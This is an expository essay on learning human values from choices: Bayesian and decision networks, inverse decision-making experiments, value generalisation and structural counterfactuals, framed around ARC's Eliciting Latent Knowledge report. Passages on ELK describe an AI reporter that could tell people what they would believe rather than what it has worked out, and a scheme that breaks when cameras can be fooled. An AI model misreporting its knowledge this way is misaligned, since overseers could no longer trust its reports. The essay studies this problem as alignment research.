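# Learning values and decisions from human reasoning when the mind is not a Bayesian network

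## The question and the concepts it rests on

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Nobody can write out in full what people want, so many alignment methods try to learn it from the choices people make, the answers they give and the outcomes they approve. This evidence is useless without a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's beliefs and values produce the choices and judgements that others observe. For example, a man who carries an umbrella may hate getting wet, or he may not mind much but be very sure that it will rain. An observer who sees him carrying it needs an assumption about how his mind works to infer how much he dislikes getting wet.

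One convenient model of human reasoning is the Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows run between variables and each variable has a probability distribution given the variables that point to it. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) traces the framework to Judea Pearl's 1980s work in statistics and computer science. Psychologists, and later economists, used it to describe how people think about causes. Hardly anyone believes that a human mind literally is such a network, so the question is what happens when a method that works in theory for people who reason this way is applied to real people.

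The clearest statement of this question is in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. They ask how people could get an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world when the cameras do not show it. Their running example treats both the AI's and the human's reasoning as calculation in a Bayesian network, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In a footnote they write that their arguments generalise immediately to richer probabilistic models. They find this "less obvious" for non-Bayesian models, though they expect the basic idea to hold for a very wide range of ways of thinking. Later they grant that a person's model of the world is not a Bayesian network, but say they believe the picture would be the same for a more realistic model. They do not prove either claim about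 non-Bayesian or more realistic models.

### Ana's network

Ana cycles or takes the bus to work. The probability of a storm on any morning is 0.3. Before leaving, she reads a forecast that is right 80% of the time on both stormy and calm mornings. If she cycles into a storm, she arrives soaked; otherwise she arrives dry.

That gives four variables: storm, forecast, transport and arrival. An arrow runs from storm to forecast, because the weather is what the forecasters are trying to track. Another runs from forecast to transport, and arrival has two arrows coming in, from storm and from transport. A variable at the tail of an arrow is a parent of the one at its head. No path along the arrows leads back to where it started, which is part of the definition. Multiplying each variable's probability given its parents yields the probability of any complete morning (the bar reads "given"):

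P(storm, forecast, transport, arrival) = P(storm) × P(forecast | storm) × P(transport | forecast) × P(arrival | storm, transport)

A full table for four yes-or-no variables takes 15 independent numbers, but this product takes only 9 because some arrows are missing. For example, we leave out the arrow from storm to transport because we assume that once the forecast is fixed, the storm makes no further difference to how Ana travels, since she cannot observe it before she chooses.

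Now she reads the forecast. Out of 100 mornings, 30 are stormy, and the forecast is for a storm on 24 of them. The other 70 are calm, but the forecast is for a storm on 14 of them. So 24 of the 38 storm forecasts are correct, and a storm forecast raises the probability of a storm from 0.30 to 24/38, or 0.63. The remaining 62 mornings have a clear forecast, and 6 of them turn stormy, so a clear forecast lowers the probability to 6/62, or 0.10. Conditioning means keeping only the cases that fit an observation and recalculating the probability from them, as she does here.

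The claim that Ana's mind is a Bayesian network has two parts. Her mind contains something equivalent to the graph and its tables, and it does the arithmetic, so that after a storm forecast her confidence in a storm is 0.63. Either part could be false of real people. Christiano and colleagues point out that drawing random cases from a network is easy, while conditioning on an observation is potentially very hard, because it means finding the best explanation for what one saw. A mind could therefore hold a good network and still not have the beliefs that follow from it.

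Feedback alone, however, does not take a person outside the framework. Cycling makes Ana fitter, and being fit makes her more likely to cycle, which looks like a forbidden loop. Ambuehl and colleagues explain that the standard remedy is to unfold the system over time. Monday's cycling affects Tuesday's fitness, which affects Tuesday's cycling, so the graph no longer has a loop.

### Seeing, setting and imagining

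Suppose a prankster hacks the weather app so that it displays a storm whatever the forecasters think. The probability of a storm is still 0.30, because changing the app does not change the weather. The prank is an intervention, meaning that someone sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Pearl calls this cutting "graph surgery". It removes the arrow from storm to forecast but leaves the arrow from forecast to transport, so the prank can still lead Ana to take the bus. If she doesn't know about the prank, she will give a storm a probability of 0.63, as she would on an ordinary morning when the app forecasts one.

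The direction of the first arrow matters, but the record of past mornings cannot show which direction is right. In a network with that arrow reversed, so that it runs from forecast to storm, a storm forecast has probability 0.38, and a storm has probability 0.63 given a storm forecast and 0.10 otherwise. This network fits the hundred mornings exactly as well as the sensible one. But it makes the forecast a cause of the weather, which implies that the prankster can raise the probability of a storm to 0.63 by setting the forecast to "storm". A method that recovers only the probabilities in someone's head therefore does not recover what that person thinks would happen if somebody changed something.

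A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose that on Tuesday the forecast was clear, Ana cycled, a storm came and she arrived soaked. Would she have been dry if the forecast had been for a storm? To answer, we keep what we learned from the actual Tuesday, that there was a storm, change the forecast to "storm", and follow the arrows forward to her transport and her arrival. With a storm forecast, the probability of a storm is therefore 0.63 when someone observes the forecast, 0.30 when someone fakes it, and 1 when someone imagines it for a day that was in fact stormy.

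Even if a person has a Bayesian network in her head, the network alone cannot answer some counterfactual questions, which is a further problem for any alignment method that depends on them. On Wednesday it was calm and the forecast was clear. If there had been a storm, would the forecast have predicted one? The service might have a fault on one day in five, at random, and publish the opposite of the truth on those days. Wednesday was evidently not such a day, so the forecast would certainly have been for a storm. Alternatively, the service's accuracy on stormy days might be independent of its accuracy on calm ones, in which case the probability is 80%. Both explanations give the same probability tables and agree about every observation and intervention. Choosing between them requires a structural causal model, which is a system of equations describing how each variable comes about, including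 the role of chance.

### Counterfactuals about Ana and counterfactuals by Ana

In this area, "counterfactual reasoning" refers to two different things that are easily confused. One is a claim about what a person would have done in other circumstances. An AI system may calculate that Ana would have taken the bus on Tuesday if the forecast had been for a storm, and this is true or false whether or not Ana ever thinks about it. The other is a thought the person has. Ana, soaked from the rain, may think, "If only I'd taken the bus, I'd be dry."

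Psychologists study the second kind. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues treat counterfactual inference as people's judgement about how an event might have turned out under different conditions. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) gives an account of how people make this judgement and supports it with experiments on colliding balls. On this account, a person needs a mental model that can generate events, and must be able to intervene on that model and simulate what follows. Gerstenberg represents the mental model as a probabilistic program rather than a Bayesian network. The program is code with random steps that produces a different course of events on each run.

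The two can disagree. Ana may sincerely say that she would have taken the bus on Tuesday if a storm had been forecast, then cycle the next time one is forecast because she is late and the bus is slow. Her answer is good evidence of how she imagines herself but weaker evidence of what she would do.

Counterfactuals can also be nested. When an AI system predicts what Ana would conclude if she thought about some proposal for a week, the prediction is a counterfactual about Ana, and it has to account for what Ana herself would imagine. The network assumption can be made at either level. An observer could include "Ana's answer" as a single variable in their own network and fill in its table from her past replies, without assuming anything about how her mind works. But past replies fill the table only for questions she has already been asked. For any other question, the observer needs a theory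 of how she reaches an answer, and that theory depends on what kind of mind she has.

### What the human model is for

Alignment methods put a human model to three uses, and each depends on a different feature of the network.

One is to infer values from choices. The usual tool is a decision network, also called an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for a choice and for what the outcome is worth to the chooser. In a small example from Jern and Kemp (2011), Alice's reward depends on her choice and on the colour that comes up in a roll, and an arrow called a knowledge edge marks whether she sees the colour before she chooses. In Ana's case, transport becomes the choice, the arrow from the forecast becomes a knowledge edge, and a value node represents how much she enjoys cycling and dislikes wet clothes. An observer then works backwards from her choice to her values.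 If Ana takes the bus after a clear forecast, she has given up a ride to avoid a roughly one-in-ten chance of rain, which suggests that she strongly dislikes rain (or was never fond of cycling). Taking the bus after a storm forecast is much weaker evidence of her tastes. To make these inferences, the observer needs the right probability for Ana's belief about rain at the moment she chose.

Another use is to predict a person's judgement in a situation they never face. People cannot look at every case that an AI system might meet, so some methods ask what they would say with more information or more time. Christiano and colleagues discuss a speculative scheme called imitative generalisation, in which a system searches through possible changes to a person's view of the world for the one that would let the person predict best. The search needs a learned function from a proposed change to the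 predictions that the person, with AI help, would make after adopting it. If Ana's mind were a Bayesian network, this function would be easy to work out. On learning that the forecast is right 95% of the time instead of 80%, she would raise her belief in a storm after a storm forecast from 0.63 to 0.89. The actual Ana might move to 0.89, to 0.95, or not at all, depending on how people revise their beliefs, and the network's numbers don't show which she would do.

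The remaining use is translation. An AI system that forecasts the weather might work with pressure and wind speed at a million points, while Ana thinks in terms of "storm". Somebody has to specify which patterns of pressure and wind count as a storm in her sense. When ARC announced its report, it identified learning this kind of mapping, from an AI's model of the world to a human's, as the core difficulty. The part of the system that would answer questions is called the reporter. The main worry is that it will give the answer a person would believe after seeing the same observations, even where the system has worked out something else. Translation doesn't depend on Ana's arithmetic, but her concepts must be definite enough to translate into.

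### What it means for a method to extend

The claim that a result "extends" to realistic minds can mean quite different things. Suppose the real Ana forgets how uncommon storms are and takes a storm forecast at its advertised 80%. A method that infers her dislike of rain by assuming she puts the chance of a storm at 0.63 will still run on her choices and produce a number. But it loses any guarantee that the number approaches the truth with enough mornings, because it now counts part of her overestimate of the storm risk as dislike of rain. Any problem the method already had is likely to remain. For example, if Ana takes the bus every morning, her choices cannot separate a strong dislike of rain from an overwhelming one, whether or not her mind is a Bayesian network.

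Generalising to realistic minds can mean that a procedure still runs, that its guarantee still holds, or that its known failure still occurs. When Christiano and colleagues expect their arguments to generalise, they mostly mean the last. Their report consists largely of strategies and the ways each could fail, and it contains no method that they believe works in the worst case. Most of the strategies would also still run, because they involve asking people to label videos or operate machinery, which a person can do whatever is going on in her head.

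One proposed solution seems to need a Bayesian network in some parts but not in others. *ELK Proposal*, an online post written in reply to the ARC report, suggests making an AI system do part of its predictive work inside an imitation of a human, so that it has to express what it has worked out in human terms. The post assumes Bayesian networks for both parties, but according to a footnote the scheme only seems to need minds for which "amount of time thinking" makes sense, so it should work with nearly anybody. The imitated human may reason badly, and the post considers fixing this with perfect inference in the human's network, then concedes that this would transfer less well to people whose thinking is not neatly a network. That concession seems too mild, because someone would first have to define perfect inference for a mind with no network. The counterexample that defeats the scheme, which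 the post credits to Evan Hubinger, does not involve networks. The system could feed the imitated human pictures from imaginary extra cameras, which would be informative in training but would mislead whenever something could fool those cameras too.

### Why a failure counts for more than a success

Christiano and colleagues organise their research as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible world where it fails. That world can be unlikely, but it must be free of contradiction and physically possible, and the strategy's answer there must be unambiguously wrong. If a method is supposed to work whatever people's minds are like, one possible mind on which it fails is enough to refute it, and a Bayesian network is a possible mind. If the method succeeds there, it has passed one test, and the breaker can try a different kind of mind.

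An alignment method presumably only has to work on human minds, so it could exploit something that real people do and Bayesian networks do not, such as noticing that a question is badly posed and asking for a better one. Such a method would fail on people whose minds were Bayesian networks but might work for everyone alive. Christiano and colleagues let the builder name an important property of human learning that the network leaves out, and the breaker must then come up with a test case that has the property. They expect the failure to reappear. They report that they tried several other simple test cases and found similar counterexamples in all of them, and they think it would be odd for a method to cope with messy reasoning but break on tidy reasoning. The second argument is about the AI's reasoning, though. They offer little beyond the footnotes about human reasoning, which is what a builder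 would try to exploit.

How much this objection matters depends on how closely people resemble the network. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Richens and Everitt that any agent, human or artificial, that generalises well across a suitable family of changed environments must have learned a causal model of the relevant variables, at least implicitly. The proof makes the network case seem less arbitrary, but it does not show that people are Bayesian networks. It covers only agents that generalise well, which people do only in some areas, and an agent can have an implicit causal model without doing the arithmetic that turns a storm forecast into 0.63.

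Christiano and colleagues think the messiness of a real AI system would make honest reporting no easier, but they allow that it could change the point at which a method starts to fail. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works as long as the AI's network has fewer than a billion parameters. The same method might work up to a trillion parameters on a realistic system, where most parameters do not belong to any single model of the world.

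## Inferring values from choices with a decision network

An observer needs a model of how values lead to choices to infer a person's values from what she chose. The observer represents the decision as a decision network, calculates what each option would be worth to the person under each set of values she might have, converts those worths into the probability that she would choose each option, and applies Bayes' rule to infer her values from her actual choice. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) calls this procedure inverse decision-making.

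### One bus trip

Ana chooses her transport knowing the forecast but not the weather. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the observer already knows the weather probabilities and is only deciding between two descriptions of her tastes:

| | Bus | Cycling in a storm | Cycling in the dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hates rain | 0 | −4 | +2 |
| Tolerates rain | 0 | +1 | +2 |

The zero for the bus is a convention, since only the differences between options affect her choice. The expected value of an option, written EU, is its value in each kind of weather, weighted by how likely Ana thinks that weather is:

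EU(option) = Σ P(weather | forecast) × value(option, weather)

After a storm forecast, she believes the probability of a storm is 24/38. Cycling is then worth (24/38) × (−4) + (14/38) × 2 = −1.79 to her if she hates rain, and (24/38) × 1 + (14/38) × 2 = 1.37 if she tolerates it. The bus is worth 0 either way.

If Ana always took the better option, one bus trip would settle the question. But people oversleep and get flat tyres, so the model needs some choice noise. The usual form is the logistic rule, where β sets how strongly expected value governs the choice:

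P(option) = exp(β × EU(option)) / Σ exp(β × EU(each option))

At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows the probability that she picks the better option approaches 1. With β = 1, she takes the bus with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.79)) = 0.86 if she hates rain and 1 / (1 + exp(1.37)) = 0.20 if she tolerates it.

Bayes' rule turns this around. If the observer starts with equal probabilities for the two descriptions and sees her take the bus after a storm forecast:

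P(hates rain | bus) = (0.86 × 0.5) / (0.86 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.81

Another bus trip after another storm forecast takes this to 0.95. If she had cycled on the first morning, it would have fallen to 0.15.

In this calculation, a bus trip after a clear forecast raises the probability that Ana hates rain only to 0.60, which is less than one might expect. Cycling is the better option after a clear forecast under either description of her tastes, so the observer has to attribute the trip mostly to error. The result changes if we add a third description, in which Ana dreads rain and cycling in a storm is worth −40. With equal starting probabilities of one third, a bus trip after a clear forecast raises the probability of dread to 0.73, while one after a storm forecast raises it only to 0.49. The observer may therefore interpret the same bus trip as a mistake or as a sign of dread, depending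 on which possible tastes the observer considered.

The observer may also be unsure what Ana knew. Suppose there is an even chance that she never looked at the forecast. If she didn't, her probability of a storm is still 0.30, and cycling is worth 0.2 to her if she hates rain and 1.7 if she doesn't, so she would take the bus with probability 0.45 or 0.15 respectively. The observer now has four combinations of tastes and knowledge to weigh. One bus trip on a morning with a storm forecast raises the probability that she hates rain to 0.79 and the probability that she read the forecast from 0.50 to 0.64.

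### What choices can reveal

If we double every value in the table and halve β, every predicted choice stays the same, so an observer can infer how much Ana dislikes rain only relative to how noisy her choices are. To get an absolute strength, the observer has to estimate β from another source or fix it by convention.

What an observer can infer also depends on which decisions they see. Suppose Ana has no choice noise, values a dry ride at +2, takes the bus after every storm forecast and cycles after every clear one. Her behaviour fits any value for a wet ride between about −18.7 and −1.2. Observing more mornings would not narrow this range, because the two forecasts only give her a storm probability of 0.63 or 0.10, and her switching point could be anywhere between them.

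In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell prove how many yes-or-no decisions an observer needs to see to learn how a person weighs two possible mistakes. For example, a doctor might treat a patient who is not having a heart attack or fail to treat one who is. A loss parameter c, between 0 and 1, measures how bad a needless treatment is, and 1 − c measures how bad a missed heart attack is. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so an observer can infer c from the probability at which the doctor starts treating. Estimating c to within ε takes a number of decisions proportional to 1/(p × ε), where p measures how often cases fall near that threshold. If every case is clear-cut, p is zero and no amount of data will identify c. For example, everyone would let a traveler go free after a perfect test came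 back negative, so that decision doesn't show how they weigh liberty against public health.

This is encouraging, because one might expect uncertainty to make values harder to infer. But the proof assumes that the observer knows the true distribution of cases, and its basic form also assumes that the doctor works out the probabilities correctly. Laidlaw and Russell relax the second assumption by letting the doctor use the best rule from a restricted set, for instance a rule that ignores some of the test results. An observer who knows the set can still recover c, and one who knows only a family of possible sets can do so under further conditions.

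Choice noise offers another way to learn the strength of a dislike. If the noisy Ana takes the bus on 86% of mornings with a storm forecast, the logistic rule with β = 1 implies that cycling is worth −1.79 to her, and therefore that a wet ride is worth −4. Her lapses provide the information that the noiseless Ana's perfect record lacked. This inference works only if lapses become rarer as the expected loss from them grows, at the rate the formula assumes, which is doubtful for lapses caused by oversleeping or flat tyres. How far a wrong assumption here can distort the answer depends on error bounds for wrong human models.

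### Whether people infer values this way

Psychologists have checked whether the conclusions people draw about each other's tastes match the calculation. Jern and Kemp used a computer game. In each round, a machine picks two different shapes out of three and displays them in two boxes, and the player chooses a shape for a third box. The player earns 10 points for each of the machine's shapes that differs from the chosen one. Before the player chooses, a card placed over the machine hides both of its boxes, only the first, or neither.

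Fifteen undergraduates tried the game with each of the three cards and then saw records of ten rounds by another player, which didn't show the player's card. After each round, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely the player was to have been using each card. They were inferring what the player could see, which in a decision network means inferring which knowledge edges are present.

A player who sees both boxes can always produce three different shapes. One who sees only one box manages it half the time, and one who sees neither manages it a third of the time. So after one round with three different shapes, the probability that the player sees both boxes is 6/11, or about 0.55, and after ten such rounds it is above 0.99. The students' ratings changed in much the same way, and their averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the predictions of a network with a perfectly maximising player.

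Jern and Kemp also tried three rival models:

- In one, the player picks each option in proportion to its expected value. The correlation was 0.61. (This rule would fail outright on Ana. With cycling at −1.79 and the bus at 0, the proportions make her certain to cycle into the rain she hates.)
- A purely logical model rules out a card only when a round would be impossible with it. Ten perfect rounds are possible with any card, if the player is lucky, so this model misses the gradual shift in people's ratings. The correlation was 0.45.
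- An ordinary Bayesian network learns which boxes depend on which, with no assumption that the player wants points. The correlation was 0.86, but the network gave all three cards equal probability after one round, and it missed the sharp change in the ratings when a player first chose a matching shape.

In a variant with 17 students, including the original fifteen, the player sees all the shapes, and the card goes on at the end and determines which of them count towards the score. The students now had to infer what the player valued. The maximising network did well again, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.51 for proportional choice and 0.71 for the logical model. The ordinary Bayesian network got zero because it could make no inference. This failure is more mathematical than psychological, since nothing in that network connects what players do with what they want. This is probably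 the study's most useful result for alignment, because even a Bayesian network that describes someone's beliefs perfectly can't be used to infer her values without an added rule for how values turn into choices.

The maximising network made identical predictions for the two versions of the game, because a player who cannot see a box behaves just like one who does not care what is in it. The students knew which version they were judging. But an observer who sees Ana cycle on both stormy and calm mornings cannot tell from her choices alone whether she is unaware of the forecast or indifferent to rain.

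These were small samples of students who had practised a simple game, so high correlations are not very surprising. As one would expect, the perfect maximiser did worst on a record with one round that made sense only if the player either could see nothing or had made a mistake. The maximising network implied with certainty that the player could see nothing, while several students explained the round as a mistake. Jern and colleagues later found directly that people do not expect others to be perfect maximisers.

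Their 2017 paper tested the logistic version on a wider range of choices. The model adds up the values of the items in each option, then applies the logistic rule, followed by Bayes' rule. They gave 85 undergraduates cards that each showed a choice someone had made between bags of candy or, for about half the students, sets of electric shocks. The students ordered 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy or could tolerate a particular shock. Taking a single candy X when candies A, B, C and D are also on offer is strong evidence of liking X. Someone who takes a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with only one candy may simply want more candy.

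The model's rank correlation with the average human ordering was 0.98 for candy and 0.90 or 0.93 for shocks, depending on how it compared one person's preference with another's. Jern and colleagues then tested two parts of Bayes' rule separately, and both seem to be needed. A model that used only how likely the choice would be if the person liked X best had a correlation of −0.51 for candy, because a person with only one bag to choose from will certainly take it, whether she likes X or not. A model that used only how surprising the choice was did better, at 0.74, but it treated an unusual choice as informative even when every bag contained X.

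Other studies extend the finding. *A decision network account of reasoning about other people's choices* (Jern and Kemp, 2015) reports four experiments in which decision networks fitted people's predictions and inferences better than the alternatives. *The Child as Econometrician* reports that a similar model fits children's judgements about what others like. The starting probabilities have had less attention, but Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni found that people prefer simple explanations when the explanation is about someone's likes and dislikes. Simplicity seemed to make no difference when the explanation was about what the person knew. To reason as people do, an observer might therefore need a bias towards simple tastes but not towards simple states of knowledge.

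These experiments show only that people find it natural to explain someone else's choice by treating the chooser as a noisy maximiser. Students who explain a stranger's choice of candy this way could be wrong about the stranger, and an alignment method needs a correct model of the person who chooses.

### Sequences of actions

Ana's mornings are separate decisions, so the observer can multiply their probabilities together. But many actions make sense only as part of a longer sequence. Suppose that if Ana cycles to work, she also has to cycle home. One day, equally reliable forecasts predict a clear morning and a stormy evening. If she hates rain, the ride in is worth 1.42 to her and the ride home −1.79, a total of −0.37. If she tolerates rain, the total is 3.27. The probability that she takes the bus is 0.59 if she hates rain and 0.04 if she tolerates it, so seeing her take the bus raises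 the observer's probability that she hates rain to 0.94. An observer who considered only the morning ride would put it at 0.60.

The general procedure is the same with a planner inside it. For each possible set of values, the observer calculates what each action is worth, counting both its immediate value and the expected value of whatever the person would do next. The logistic rule turns these totals into action probabilities, and Bayes' rule combines them:

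P(values | actions) ∝ P(values) × P(action 1 | situation 1, values) × P(action 2 | situation 2, values) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total over all candidate values makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computer scientists call this inference inverse planning, or inverse reinforcement learning when the unknown is a reward function, which scores every state the person might be in.

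In *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models* (Verma and Rao, 2005), an artificial agent learns a probabilistic graphical model of its surroundings, then uses it both to plan routes through a simple maze and to infer where an observed teacher is heading. It can imitate the teacher even when the demonstration ends early, because a partial route fits some destinations better than others.

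The ideal planner is the weak point of this method. In the commuting example, the figure of 0.94 holds only if Ana thought about the evening before she left in the morning. If she didn't, the observer has mistaken a lapse for foresight. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out that people plan poorly and inconsistently over time, which is a reason to replace the ideal planner with a biased one written as a program.

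### Inferring values from other values

Ana will face only a small part of the choices that bear on what she wants, however long an observer watches her. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. Most people would strongly prefer not to have a scorpion in the bedroom, but hardly any of them have ever had occasion to show it. Data about other people can fill some gaps, as when a music service predicts whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band. Such data helps less with highly personal circumstances, and there is none for things that have never happened. The problem grows with the power of the AI system, because a system that can bring about more outcomes has to be right about more of them.

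The proposed solution is to treat what someone values as evidence about what else she values. Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine would help, so she presumably values being vaccinated, even if nobody has ever offered her a vaccine. Conversely, if she gets a flu jab, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. Similarly, anyone can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens the health and safety that nearly everyone cares about.

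Ordinary utility functions cannot support this inference, because they record how much a person values each outcome but not why. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude from Miriam's flu jab that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. That would explain the jab but give no reason to expect her to wash her hands.

An appendix by de Font-Reaulx gives a formula. The person has a causal Bayesian network in which an outcome o affects other outcomes x₁ to xₙ. The value of o is its intrinsic value r(o), which it has for its own sake, plus the difference it makes to each of the others:

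V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(not x) P(not x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | not o) + V(not x) P(not x | not o)]

Suppose a storm is forecast on a morning when the buses are on strike, and Ana has no cycling cape. She has a 0.63 chance of arriving soaked, and a cape that keeps her dry in nine storms out of ten would cut this to 0.06. If she hates rain, arriving soaked instead of dry lowers her utility by 6 units, so the cape is worth 0.57 × 6 ≈ 3.4 units. If she tolerates rain, it is worth 0.6. An observer who has seen only one bus trip, and so assigns a probability of 0.81 to her hating rain, would expect her to value the cape at about 2.9, even though she has never chosen or refused one.

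The conditional probabilities in the formula are a simplification. Cyclists wear capes mostly when it rains, so among the cyclists Ana sees, those in capes may be wetter than those without. Read literally, the formula could therefore imply that a cape is harmful. So de Font-Reaulx specifies that o is an intervention in the person's own model, which changes whether she has a cape without changing her belief about the weather. The full version goes further and uses the probability that x would happen if o happened.

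The sum in the appendix can also give the wrong total. Suppose V(flu) is −10 for Miriam, and lost wages account for 4 of those 10 units. If the list of outcomes that a vaccine affects includes both flu and lost wages, the sum counts the wages twice. Listing only the vaccine's immediate effects avoids this when the effects form a simple chain. The sum is still wrong when two effects matter only in combination, like finding a left glove and a right one.

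This helps with some unprecedented outcomes more than others. The formula requires Ana's own beliefs about what causes what, and a person who has never considered a new technology may have no beliefs about its effects. An observer would have to predict what she would come to believe, which could be as hard as predicting what she would want. If an outcome affects something she values for its own sake but has never had reason to show, no chain of instrumental reasoning will reveal it. The method seems best suited to cases like the scorpion, where the situation is new but the harm and the way it comes about are familiar. Some catastrophes would be like this, and de Font-Reaulx is probably right that an ordinary person's attitude to those is easy to infer.

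De Font-Reaulx's evidence that values have this structure is neuroscience that explains much of human motivation by calculations of expected value. People also reason about each other in this way. In interviews for *Theory of mind on demand*, a participant inferred a parent's intention from both what the parent did and what was important to her. But neither kind of evidence shows that one person's values fit together in a single network without gaps or conflicts, which is an assumption of the formula.

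De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes it barely affects his health. Writing out the network makes it easy to put in the true probabilities and recalculate, and the value of smoking then turns negative. The paper leaves open whether an AI system should act on the person's current value or the corrected one.

### Which steps need the graph

Bayes' rule requires only a starting probability for each candidate set of values and the probability that a person with those values would make the observed choice. Any model of the person that supplies the second probability will do, whether it is a network, a program or a table of past behaviour. The logistic rule requires only one number per option, however that number was obtained. If Ana truthfully told the observer that she put the chance of a storm at 0.63, the observer could do the bus-trip calculation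 without a graph of her beliefs.

The graph is used before that, to supply her beliefs and keep the calculation small. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations, but if none has more than two parents, 120 numbers are enough to specify all their probabilities. Missing arrows also often let the observer do the sums a few variables at a time. If everything in a mind affected everything else, Bayes' rule would still be correct, but nobody could apply it exactly.

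The observer also assumes independence when multiplying probabilities across choices. The rise from 0.81 to 0.95 after a second bus trip depends on the assumption that, given Ana's tastes, a lapse on one morning is unrelated to a lapse on another. If her bike has been in the repair shop all week, the second trip adds almost no evidence about her tastes. The observer can fix this by adding the bike's availability to the network, but has to think of that possibility first.

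A network with a fixed list of variables can misread choices made for reasons outside that list. If Ana takes the bus to sit with a friend and the network contains no friend, each trip on a stormy morning counts as evidence that she hates rain, and more data makes the observer more confident in the mistake. Davidson (2025) notes that earlier models of goal inference dealt with much simpler goals than people invent for themselves, such as reaching a particular place. The suggested replacement still uses Bayes' rule, but searches over programs that produce rewards instead of relying on a fixed list.

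Inferring values from other values relies most heavily on the graph, because it uses the direction of the arrows. If Ana had the reversed network and believed that forecasts cause the weather, she would still choose exactly as the sensible Ana does on every ordinary morning, so an observer who has only their commuting record could not tell the two apart. But on a day when she has to cycle and hates rain, she would value having someone set the app to "clear" instead of "storm" at 3.2 units, because she thinks it would lower the chance of a storm from 0.63 to 0.10. The sensible Ana would see no point in changing the app.

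## Using what a person would conclude in a situation that never occurs

Some alignment methods depend on what a person would have done or thought if things had been different. For example, Ana took the bus on Thursday, when a storm was forecast. An observer can learn about her tastes from that trip, but it is harder to know whether she would have cycled if the forecast had been clear.

### Pearl's three steps

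Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, answers such questions with a structural causal model, in which chance enters as background causes that the model does not explain. The procedure has three steps:

1. Abduction: use what actually happened to update the probabilities of the background causes.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in question with the imagined value.
3. Prediction: keep the updated background causes and recompute everything that depends on the changed variable.

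Imagining that something had been the case is different from learning that it was. Pearl notes that most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". We judge the first sentence by holding on to the fact that Kennedy died, and the second by rerunning history without Oswald's shot, which leaves open whether Kennedy dies. Similarly, if the observer learns that Thursday's forecast really was clear, Ana still took the bus, despite the clear forecast. If the observer only imagines a clear forecast, Ana might have travelled another way.

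### One morning, two answers

Ana's choice on Thursday had two hidden causes, her tastes and whatever produces the noise in her choices. With β = 1 and the two descriptions of her tastes from the earlier bus-trip calculation, abduction gives a probability of 0.81 that she hates rain and 0.19 that she tolerates it. The action step sets the forecast to clear, so she would have put the chance of a storm at 0.10. Cycling would then have been worth 1.42 to her if she hates rain and 1.90 if she tolerates it. The logistic rule turns these values into cycling probabilities of 0.805 and 0.870.

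If we draw her choice noise afresh for the imagined morning, the answer is the average of those two probabilities, weighted by how likely each description is:

P(would have cycled) = 0.81 × 0.805 + 0.19 × 0.870 = 0.82

This calculation uses the bus trip as evidence about Ana's tastes but not about her choice noise. Suppose instead that the noise is a number that measures how awkward cycling is each morning, and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It is low when she slept well and high when she is tired or a tyre is flat. She cycles if the number is below her probability of cycling, which gives the same choice probabilities as the logistic rule.

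An Ana who hates rain cycles after a storm forecast if her number is below 0.143 and after a clear one if it is below 0.805. She took the bus on Thursday, so her number was above 0.143. If we keep that number and change only the forecast, she cycles if it lies between 0.143 and 0.805, which has probability

(0.805 − 0.143) / (1 − 0.143) = 0.77

For an Ana who tolerates rain, the two thresholds are 0.797 and 0.870, and the probability is

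(0.870 − 0.797) / (1 − 0.797) = 0.36

Weighting these as before gives

P(would have cycled) = 0.81 × 0.77 + 0.19 × 0.36 = 0.69

The answer is lower because the bus trip is evidence that Thursday was a bad day for cycling, possibly for a reason that a clear forecast would not have changed, such as a flat tyre. The drop is largest if Ana tolerates rain, because then she would have taken the bus only on an unusually bad day.

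### Why her behaviour cannot settle it

The two versions of Ana's choice noise predict the same behaviour as each other on every morning, so observing more mornings would not distinguish them. The observer would need to see the same morning twice, once with each forecast. In Pearl's medical equivalent, no experiment can measure what fraction of the patients who recovered with a treatment would have stayed ill without it, because nobody can test the same patient both ways.

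More than two answers are possible. Suppose that whatever makes Ana reluctant to cycle after a storm forecast makes her keener to cycle after a clear one. This is odd, but we can set up the noise this way without changing any of her choice probabilities, and the answer then rises to 0.95. Her choice probabilities are compatible with every answer from 0.69 to 0.95.

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, calls this kind of choice "arbitrary and unfalsifiable" and shows how large its effects can be. In an invented drug trial, average health is 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice took a dose of 4 and scored 5. At the higher dose, she would have scored 6.9 if patients who do badly at one dose also do badly at the other, or 12.6 if they do well at the other. The trial data fit both assumptions equally well.

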